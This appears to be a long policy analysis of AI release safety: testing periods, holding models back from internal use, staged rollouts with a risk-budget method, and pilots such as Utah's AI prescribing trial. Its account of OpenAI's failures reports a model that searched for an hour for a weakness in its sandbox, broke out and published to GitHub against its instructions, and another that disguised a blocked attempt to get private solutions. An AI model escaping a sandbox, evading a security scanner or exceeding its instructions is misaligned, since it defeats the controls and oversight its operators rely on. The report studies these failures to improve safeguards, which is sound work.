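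On 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

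The case is a good reason to test the final version of every release. From its name, the model sounds like a modest update to one OpenAI had launched weeks earlier, but a company that relied on the earlier results would have missed both declines. These faults would also have mattered more than usual because people were meant to supervise this model less.

The cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI's release process is sound. OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and made the decision, so it could have decided the other way. An outsider would need the scores, the pass marks and the date the company set those marks to tell whether a rule or a judgement stopped the release. Even so, cancelling a launch a few weeks before it is due shows that a company can stop a release, which a written policy alone cannot show. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority as only a claim until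 someone has used or tested it.

OpenAI had been tightening its requirements since the Hugging Face break-in in July. In August, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run would remain on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

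OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the stricter process from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Before public release, the company also runs a wider set of alignment and safety tests and rechecks the latest models' defences with automated attacks. For its most capable models, it brings in outside testers and checks alerts from internal use for changes in behaviour. If the evidence is insufficient, it may stop training or withhold the model.

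Each of these steps can take time, but only some of the delay makes a release safer. A week spent investigating an odd result may prevent serious harm, but nobody learns anything by waiting for a free testing cluster. OpenAI could make its account more useful by reporting how long each step took and how often that step changed a release.

### Should there be a minimum test period?

A fixed minimum testing period would be simple to enforce, because an outsider would need only two dates, the day testers received the release version and the day the public did. Managers could not shorten the tests to meet a launch date, and if every developer faced the same rule, none would fall behind a rival by obeying it. The minimum would also leave time for testers to object and for slow discoveries, such as the GPT-4 capabilities that took two months to find.

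Calendar time is a poor measure of testing effort, though. Suppose a laboratory has ten testers, releases a model every 30 days and tests each one for 30 days. Each model gets 300 tester-days. Under a 60-day minimum, two models would be in testing at any time. With the testers split evenly between them, each model would get five testers for 60 days, which is still 300 tester-days. The rule would delay every release by a month, but each model would get no more testing unless the laboratory hired more testers or released models less often.

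The same period would also be too short for some changes and too long for others. A new model that can run for days unattended may need months of testing, while each day of delay in patching a security hole may increase the danger. Developers might respond by starting the period with an early checkpoint, or by bundling changes so that they wait only once.

Testing has its own risks, and a longer testing period could increase them. OpenAI says the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their cyber abilities. Keeping such models running for another month only to satisfy a rule would add risk. A developer would have to secure the test environment first, or finish the most dangerous tests early and shut down the versions with reduced safeguards.

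A minimum testing period seems worth having for new frontier models, provided that it starts when testers receive the frozen release version and that the developer must also complete a list of checks published in advance. The minimum prevents a rushed review, but without the list a developer could wait out the period while doing little testing. Smaller changes could have shorter periods, and urgent security fixes could go out immediately with a full check afterwards. There is no good evidence yet for choosing 30 days over 60. Developers could start to provide it by publishing the day on which testers found each serious problem. If testers are regularly still finding serious problems when the period ends, the period is too short.

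## Holding a new model back from internal use

A minimum test period before public release can start too late, because the developer's staff may already have used the model for weeks or months. Internal deployment means using a model for the developer's own real work, often before release. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies often use new models this way to advance their AI research.

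Using a new model internally before its release can give a developer a valuable head start. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, calling GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said the model had brought some plans forward by about six months. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Axios reported that soon after Astra's launch, OpenAI revealed that it had an even stronger unreleased model, which had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

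Heavy internal use can expose a laboratory to rare faults before a model is released. Suppose 2,000 researchers each give a new model ten tasks a day for the 60 days before its release. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would occur about 12 times in that period. The stakes may also be higher than in public use. A customer's agent can usually reach only what the customer has connected to it, but an agent inside the laboratory may be able to edit the company's code, start jobs on its computers and read unreleased research.

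Some of the work that a model does in internal use goes into building the next model. If the first model weakens a safety test or corrupts training data, its successor may inherit the fault, and the staff who check the successor may rely on the weakened test. Any fault in the successor would remain even if the developer withdrew the first model.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier in development and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. It also points out that someone could steal a powerful model's weights from storage. Keeping staff from using the model does not prevent such a theft.

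*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's public release can make matters worse unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the laboratory keeps advancing with a model that outsiders cannot examine. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Such a pause would not by itself stop Anthropic's staff from using them.

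### The proposed waiting periods

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's proposal for a longer wait required by law, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

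Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes keeping each new checkpoint out of general internal use for 10 days at first, a period that might later rise to 90. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that only models at least nine months old should do or assist AI research. A release-first rule would let a developer use a model for AI research only after releasing it publicly, whatever its age.

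| Proposal | Length of wait | What it blocks | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days, perhaps longer later | Improving future AI | After training |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Improving future frontier models | After training |
| Wang | 10 days at first, perhaps 90 later | All internal use except safety testing | When an auditor receives the model's fingerprint |
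| AI Futures Project | About nine months | AI research | When training ends |
| Release-first rule | Until public release | AI research | No fixed period |

Most of these rules cover only AI research, so an untested model could still manage the company's servers or pay its suppliers on the day training ended. Wang's rule covers those uses too, so it limits untested operational risk the most during the wait, even though her starting period is the shortest.

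A rule that restricts only research use can also reverse the usual order of access, for example by letting customers use a model while its developer must wait nine months to use it for research. The AI Futures Project thinks this improves society's ability to respond. It is good for customers only if the model has passed its release tests, because otherwise they will be the first to find its faults.

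A release-first rule guarantees that public release comes before internal use, but it also gives a developer a reason to hurry the release so that its researchers can start using the model. It would also keep a model that is too dangerous to release out of all AI research, including safety research, unless the rule made an exception.

Wang would let a developer keep training a checkpoint during its wait, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. She also worries that improvements in training methods would accumulate during a ban, so the first model trained afterwards could be a much bigger jump than testers were used to.

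### Starting the clock and enforcing the wait

Wang's waiting period starts when the developer files a hash of the checkpoint's exact weights with an auditor, so the developer cannot secretly replace the tested version with another. But the hash covers only the weights, so a developer could wait the full period and then give the model untested tools and permissions. The auditor should therefore also receive a list of the model's tools and permissions.

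The wait would be less disruptive than it sounds because developers would file checkpoints throughout training. If a laboratory files one every ten days and the wait is 30 days, its staff get nothing new for the first month, then a new version every ten days, each about a month old. Testers have three checkpoints waiting at any time, so they may be able to give each only ten days of full-time work.

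A developer might try to avoid the wait by calling each version a minor update. Wang's rule covers a model family as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This reference point is sensible because small improvements count once they add up. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and a minimum capability level would exclude harmless models.

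Someone also has to check which model was used for each task. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose logging the user, time and model for each internal use, along with any AI research jobs it launched. An auditor could compare the logs with the filing dates. The logs would be weaker evidence if the company could relabel a new model as an old one, so the auditor would need to match a sample of entries to the weights that ran.

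Deciding what counts as AI research is harder, because a model that fixes a slow data-processing program may speed up both customer service and the training of its successor. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such work. Under Wang's rule, auditors would mostly have the easier job of finding out whether the model ran outside safety testing at all.

Exceptions make any rule harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Under Wang's narrow emergency exception, the auditor could approve a single checkpoint if a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained a model that could counter it. The approval would cover only that incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke it.

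For now, Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary commitment, and the company faces no legal penalty if it shortens it. Its embedded evaluators could at least report whether it waits the full 14 days.

### How much a wait slows development

Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod" for AI that helps to build better AI. Gould and Bostock tested that idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), using the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of how quickly AI might improve once it does more of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time.

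The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts, each wait costs:

delay = length of wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

If a new model makes research 50 per cent faster than its predecessor, waiting 60 days to use it delays research by 60 × (1 − 1/1.5), or 20 days. These delays accumulate over successive models. Suppose each model takes 12 months of work at the speed of people without AI. The laboratory starts with model A, which doubles that speed, and models B, C and D raise it to three, four and six times the speed without AI.

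| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| C | Month 10 | Month 10.7 | 0.7 months |
| D | Month 13 | Month 14.2 | 1.2 months |
| E | Month 15 | Month 16.8 | 1.8 months |

Three waits totalling six months delay model E by less than two months. The delay would be longer with more models or larger jumps between them. For instance, six 60-day waits that each caused a 21-day delay would add up to a delay of 126 days, although Gould and Bostock's simulation is far more detailed than this arithmetic.

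By the same formula, with a 50 per cent speed-up, a company that waits 14 days alone loses less than five days per model. This small loss makes Anthropic's commitment fairly easy to keep while its rivals do nothing, but it also means the commitment slows development very little.

Lifland gets similar results for the proposed law. He estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the arrival of AI that outperforms the best human researchers by about two months, and of AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. With a 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. His estimates and those of Gould and Bostock both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

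### What would change the estimate

In the estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. If the law took effect later, there would be less of the acceleration left to slow down. If it covered only major new models, a developer could speed up its research with a series of exempt updates.

The result also depends on how much AI speeds up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If new models were barely better researchers than old ones, waiting to use them would hardly slow research. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because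 people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development have little reason to object to the wait.

Small changes to the model can move its dates a long way. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) built a version in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value outside the laboratory. That version predicts that AI will surpass top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. When he let that judgement improve as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moved to June 2027. The 20-month difference is almost five times the 126-day delay, so the 126-day figure is only a rough estimate.

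Longer waits would delay superintelligence more, though perhaps by less per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of the 14-day wait produces about 2.6 days of delay, compared with 2.1 for each day of the 60-day wait. At the lower rate, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months. This rough extrapolation suggests that the nine-month proposal is closer to the right length if the aim is to gain a year.

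Limiting computing power might be a more direct way to gain a year. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research on AI capabilities at 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the fastest period of AI progress by about that long. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer such caps to waiting periods but think the best policy would combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research.

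### Time to test is a separate aim

If a laboratory left a new model untouched for nine months, its research would slow down, but its staff would learn nothing more about the model's faults. A wait can also give testers the time they need while barely slowing development, so a finding that it delays superintelligence by only 37 days does not show that it is useless.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also recently delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Lifland estimates that delaying the main training run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. But 100 people can do a lot of safety work in six weeks.

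Fourteen days looks short for testing. It contains ten working days, and *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that, under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days are appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. If a team takes 60 days on average to discover a particular dangerous ability, as in the earlier example based on GPT-4, it has a 21 per cent chance of finding it within 14 days and a 78 per cent chance within 90.

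Wang expects the waiting period to lengthen as models improve, because some faults appear only when many agents work together, a task runs for a long time or a model accumulates memories. A fixed wait ends even if the tests have found something alarming, so a rule meant to give time for testing also needs pass marks.

### The failures OpenAI found

Some faults may not appear until people start using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. After running its usual tests and giving a limited group of staff monitored access, OpenAI found behaviour that the tests had missed.

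In one case, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a public challenge called the NanoGPT speedrun. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but under the challenge's rules, entrants were to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the challenge's rules. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox (the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet), found one and published its work. Earlier models had stopped trying when they reached the same barrier.

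In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. OpenAI observes that each step could look acceptable on its own, even though the whole sequence would not.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the model became worse at retaining its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to retain them better. A new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, including a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out.

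OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It did not publish how many tasks the model had done before or after, so readers cannot tell how common the failures were or how much the changes reduced them.

### Would a wait without use have found them?

Extending the testing period alone would probably not have helped. OpenAI's tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and running them for 60 days instead of ten would not have produced a task long enough for the model to spend an hour attacking its sandbox.

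Better tests might have found these faults, though. OpenAI presents the case as a lesson about internal use, but it says the GitHub upload happened during an internal evaluation. The attempt to get private solutions also involved a system for grading answers. Neither failure seems to have depended on many employees using the model for everyday work. Testers could have given the model long tasks in a sealed copy of the company's systems, with decoy credentials and a fake public website, and watched what it did when it met an obstacle.

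Testers would still have had to think of the right situations. The first failure depended on two contradictory sets of instructions, and real work produces such conflicts without anyone planning them. Limited use is therefore likely to reveal some faults that even careful testers miss.

Using a new model internally can also cause harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The published method was harmless. If the model had instead uploaded customers' data or its own weights, closing the submission would not have undone the leak. The company therefore has good reason to finish the sandbox and the monitor before any staff use the model, and a waiting period gives it time to do so.

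### Combining a wait with limited use

A plan that Anthropic published on its alignment research blog in 2025 already puts testing before use. The company would test a model for misalignment, rewind part of its training if necessary, and then begin using it both internally and externally with substantial monitoring. A stricter version would separate ordinary internal work from AI research, and open the research last. The periods here are only examples:

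| Period | What the model may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | Run in sealed tests, including tasks that last several days | No serious finding is unresolved |
| Days 31–60 | Do low-stakes work for 50 named staff, under a monitor that can stop it | The model passes new tests based on every incident |
| Days 61–90 | Work for all staff, but not on AI research | The monitor catches most planted misbehaviour |
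| After day 90 | Assist AI research, with human approval for changes to training or safety tests | Access continues only while the monitoring works |

This would satisfy a 90-day version of Amodei's proposal, which blocks only work on future models. It would not satisfy a 90-day version of Wang's rule, because staff would begin ordinary work on day 31. Her rule would fit if its blanket ban lasted 30 days and a separate, longer ban covered AI research.

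The limited stage cannot prove that wider use is safe. If 50 people each give the model five tasks a day for 20 working days, it does 5,000 tasks. If none of them leads to a serious incident, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. At that rate, 2,000 researchers giving the model ten tasks each a day would see 12 serious incidents daily. The monitor therefore has to stay on when access widens, and the model should be allowed to draft documents before it is allowed to change training code or reach the internet.

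The holding period needs a separate rule for fixes. If every change to the weights restarted the full 90 days, a developer that found a moderate fault on day 80 would be tempted to leave it unfixed. Instead of restarting, the developer could return the corrected model to sealed testing, repeat the tests for the most serious harms and every test based on an earlier incident, and then resume at the stage the model had reached. If the corrected model also gained substantial new abilities, it would start again from day 1.

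## Releasing in stages

In a staged rollout, a release goes first to a small share of users or tasks and expands only when set conditions are met. For example, a developer might open a new model to 50 named staff before the rest of the company. The same approach works for a public release, or for a hospital changing a system it bought. The organisation learns how the new version behaves in real use while most people stay on the old one.

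### Planning the stages

The organisation first chooses who will get the new version. A random sample of ordinary users is usually the best choice, because engineers can compare its results with everyone else's over the same days. If wrong refunds rise in both groups during a holiday sale, the new version is probably not the cause.

Before the release, the organisation also decides what it will measure and which results would make it widen, hold or withdraw the new version. A rule for serious failures needs some thought because even an acceptable system fails occasionally. Suppose a firm would accept one serious failure in a million tasks but not one in 100,000, and the first stage covers 300,000 tasks:

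| Rule | Chance of stopping an acceptable version | Chance of stopping an unacceptable version |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one failure | 26% | 95% |
| Stop after two failures | 4% | 80% |

The firm could combine the rules by holding the rollout to investigate after one failure and withdrawing the new version after two.

Holding is useful only if the organisation learns something in the meantime. Krentsel and colleagues propose using each failure in deployment to revise the written requirements, the assumptions about real conditions or the tests, and then testing again.

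Changes to prompts and settings also need to be released in stages. In April 2026, according to paddo, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three changes. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any future change that might make the model less capable.

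### Four ways to limit a release

A firm can reduce the expected harm from a release by limiting how many tasks the new version handles, who uses it, what it may do, or which actions it may take without approval.

Limiting the **share of traffic** sent to a new version reduces how often it is used. paddo describes how Amazon releases a software change to one machine, then a small region, then larger ones, and takes most of a week to reach them all. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, releases changes to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of users, and spends six hours at each stage.

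Starting with trusted users, such as staff or vetted customers, makes deliberate misuse less likely. They may also report faults more carefully than the public would, but their requests may be unusual.

Limiting **permissions or autonomy** makes failures less severe. The refund assistant could begin by drafting refunds for staff to pay, then pay up to $20 on its own, then up to $200. Every customer could use it from the start, so evidence would accumulate quickly, but only about the actions it was allowed to take. Drafting refunds, for example, would not show how the assistant handles a payment that times out.

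Requiring **human approval** reduces the chance that a failure causes harm. If the reviewer notices a wrong refund, the firm can learn from the mistake without paying it. But reviewing 300,000 tasks at one minute each takes 5,000 hours, and reviewers may become less attentive when almost everything they see is correct.

A firm can combine these limits, but it should relax them one at a time so that it can trace any rise in losses to its cause.

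### How long each stage should last

Suppose a system does a million tasks a day and fails seriously once in 100,000, and that the detection lag, the time from the first sign of a problem to the recognition of what it means, is two days. By the rule of three, about 300,000 tasks give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Share of traffic | Time for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Expected failures during a two-day lag |
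|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days | 0.2 |
| 5% | 6 days | 1 |
| 25% | Just over 1 day | 5 |
| 100% | About 7 hours | 20 |

Staging limits the harm during the lag, but revealing a rare failure still takes the same amount of use. A firm that releases to 1 per cent of traffic for three days and sees nothing wrong has a 26 per cent chance of having encountered the fault.

Common faults are much easier to catch. If the system failed once in 1,000 tasks, then at 1 per cent of traffic the firm would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure within about seven hours. It could expect 20 failures during the two-day lag, compared with 2,000 at full release.

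Instead of spending 30 days at 1 per cent to find the rarer fault, the firm could spend a week at 1 per cent and then a week at 5 per cent. By the end of the second week, 320,000 of the system's tasks would be at least two days old, which is enough time for the firm to have recognised any failures among them. The firm would have a 96 per cent chance of finding the fault within the 14 days, and would still expect only one failure during a two-day lag at 5 per cent.

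Stages shorter than the lag offer much less protection. If this system followed Vercel's schedule and then went to full release, it would reach every user after 24 hours. Even if the first task failed, nobody would understand the problem until the end of the second day, after about 12 failures, compared with 20 under an immediate full release. Vercel's timing may suit faults that break a web page at once, but it would be too fast for this system.

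Staging also delays improvements. Suppose a system handles 1 million tasks a day, and a new version removes a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Keeping 99 per cent of traffic on the old version for 30 days would allow about 2,970 failures that an immediate release would have prevented. A firm should therefore release a well-understood fix faster than a new ability.

When several rollouts run at once, few tasks test the changes in combination. If two changes each go to a random 1 per cent of traffic, only 0.01 per cent of tasks use both, or 100 a day. At that rate, the combination would take more than eight years to reach 300,000 tasks. Firms should test important combinations before release or widen the changes one at a time.

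The old and new versions also have to work side by side. paddo reports that Microsoft's Azure Front Door service was down for eight and a half hours in October 2025 after a customer's valid settings passed through two versions of its control system and triggered a hidden bug. Azure had a staged rollout and a saved working configuration, but no test that covered both versions together.

### Setting each stage from a risk budget

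Most firms choose the percentage of users who get the release at each stage by habit. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes calculating it from the harm the firm is willing to accept over the whole rollout.

The cost of a rollout is the difference between what happened to the people who got the new version and what would have happened to them on the old one. The firm can never observe this directly, because each person gets only one version at a time. It has to estimate the difference from the people who stayed on the old version. The algorithm works as follows:

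1. Before the release, set a budget for total harm and a tolerance, which is the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget.
2. Divide the tolerance among the stages. A 5 per cent tolerance spread evenly over ten stages allows about 0.51 per cent for each.
3. Before each stage, use all the results so far to estimate how well each version performs and how uncertain those estimates are.
4. Give the new version to the largest number of people, m, that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within that stage's tolerance.
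5. Run the stage, add its results to the data and repeat from step 3. If no value of m is safe enough, nobody gets the new version in the next stage.

Step 4 amounts to finding the largest m for which:

estimated harm so far + expected harm from m more people + z × uncertainty ≤ budget

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the total harm, and z depends on the stage's tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.51 per cent, z is about 2.57. The calculation reduces to a quadratic equation, which a computer can solve instantly.

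Suppose a firm sets a budget of $1,000. Its results vary from customer to customer with a standard deviation of $10. Before the release, it has no reason to think that either version is better, and its uncertainty about each version's average has a standard deviation of $1. For the first stage, the uncertainty about total harm is:

√(2m² + 200m)

The 200m term comes from variation between customers (10² + 10² for each one). The 2m² term comes from uncertainty about the two averages (1² + 1²), and it grows faster because a mistake about an average affects every customer. Setting 2.57 times the square root of their sum equal to $1,000 gives a first stage of 229 customers.

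If there are 10,000 customers in each stage and the old version performs as expected, the size of the second stage depends on the first stage's results:

| Average result with the new version | Customers who get it in the next stage |
|---|---|
| Same as the old version | About 390 |
| $1 worse | About 160 |
| $2 worse | About 50 |
| $3 worse | None |

When the new version does $3 worse, the first stage has cost only an estimated $687 of the $1,000. The algorithm still stops because the true cost could be considerably higher.

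The algorithm never gives the new version to more than half the users, since equal groups allow the most precise comparison. The firm has to decide separately whether to move from 50 to 100 per cent.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One person's result must not depend on which version other people have, and results must arrive before the firm plans the next stage. Results must also be independent, and the new version must not get worse during the rollout. The method is derived for results that follow a bell curve, but it works more widely because totals over many people are close enough to one.

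Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 rollouts for each of several kinds of data. Each rollout had ten stages of 500 people. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, about 1.2 per cent of rollouts exceeded the budget, even when the data were yes-or-no results or had more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. The control failed when the new version got steadily worse at every stage, because the algorithm kept basing its plans on earlier, better results.

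In other simulations, the new version was harmful at first and later became beneficial. With a small budget and a low tolerance, some of these rollouts never reached half the users. Reserving part of the budget for later stages made the rollouts faster, because some budget was left when the new version improved. Reserving budget would suit a firm that expects to fix faults during the rollout.

Li and colleagues also compared the method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had chosen their stages without a set budget, but their schedule roughly matched one that the algorithm produced with a reserved budget. This is modest evidence, because the researchers couldn't use individual results under privacy rules and had to simulate them from group averages.

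The method is much less suitable for rare disasters. Suppose the new version causes a $100,000 loss once in 100,000 uses, an average of $1 per use. If each of the 229 customers in the first stage used it once, there would be a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing the loss. The firm would see a standard deviation of $10 and widen the release, although the true figure is about $316. If the firm knew the true figure, the algorithm would give the new version to only one customer in the first stage. The method works best for frequent, measurable problems such as complaints or failed payments. A firm needs to control rare disasters by other means, such as payment limits.

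An extended version of the algorithm can track several measures at once, for example by counting only the worst effect on each person. It needs more computation and usually widens the release more slowly.

### GPT-2 and release by size

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it was concerned that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. At that point it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

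The delay gave OpenAI and outside researchers nine months to look for misuse and study ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI could still withhold larger versions during that time, but it could not take back those that people had already downloaded. The lack of misuse of one version was also weak evidence about the next, larger one, since a larger model may be useful for purposes a smaller one is not.

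OpenAI did not fully control the schedule. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released a model the same size as OpenAI's largest, which they had built from OpenAI's published description. A staged release can give society time to prepare only until someone else releases a similar model.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic used a different kind of restriction in November 2026, when it offered two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Gangwar's (2026) news report on the launch adds that Mythos lacks those safeguards.

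This arrangement limits access according to which users are trusted and what they are permitted to do, but it is not a staged rollout in the usual sense. Both versions came out on the same day, and the announcement does not describe Mythos's restricted period as a trial before general release. For abilities that could help an attacker, a permanent restriction may make more sense than one that ends once early users behave well. Vetted laboratories have little reason to misuse the model, so their record is weak evidence of what the public would do with it.

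Fable's use provides evidence about Mythos on some questions. If the model they share tends to ignore instructions during long tasks, the problem may appear sooner in Fable because it has many more users. But Fable's use cannot show what happens without the safeguards.

Someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may gain some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos's users. With Mythos, the risk grows with the number of approved organisations, and Anthropic says the programmes have recently expanded. If each organisation had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of misusing the model or letting someone else do so, the chance of at least one case in a given year would be about 10 per cent with 100 organisations and 63 per cent with 1,000.

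Anthropic can at least withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls. Gangwar notes that earlier Fable and Mythos models were pulled because of government directives.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a state-authorised pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. It relaxes human approval in stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's own announcement:

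| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two approve every prescription beforehand | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect and escalation | Not stated |

The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which one physician approves each early prescription, and reviews are daily in the second stage and cover a weekly sample in the third.

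The pilot also limits how much damage a mistake could do. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, it covers only adults and topical treatments, excludes severe acne, and lets the system choose only from approved treatment plans. The contract with Nolla, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol. Nolla also cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm.

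The patient numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. This table gives the chance that a group of patients includes at least one case of a harm, with 3,000 patients added for comparison:

| Patients | Harm to 1 in 100 | Harm to 1 in 1,000 | Harm to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |

If none of the first 500 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. Some harms may also take longer to appear than the four or eight weeks a stage might last.

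The test of agreement with physicians is also fairly rough. A system that disagreed with them on 8 per cent of patients would still have about an 18 per cent chance of meeting the 95 per cent target in a group of 100. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because two doctors may reasonably prefer different creams, and one missed allergy could matter more than five such disagreements.

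In the last stage, about 30,000 patients would have to use the app before the physicians' 10 per cent sample had a 95 per cent chance of including an error that affects one patient in 1,000. Physicians also review every reported side effect, so they should learn sooner about errors that patients notice. The sample is more important for errors that patients don't report, such as when the system mistakes another skin condition for acne and the patient stops using the app.

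This seems a reasonable compromise for mild acne, because most mistakes should be reversible and a patient can message a physician at any time. The same numbers would be far too small for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

Utah has tightened the conditions for another pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Under the revised rule, each group of medicines advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A group that made up 2 per cent of prescriptions might have advanced under the old rule after about five of its own. It would now need 250, which would take about 12,500 prescriptions across all groups.

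In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, partly because they feared the AI would approve renewals without enough clinical oversight. The state refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it did not settle whether later stages, with less review, would be safe. Still, the state promised to share the pilot's data with the board and kept the power to cancel the pilot.

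### Where staging fails

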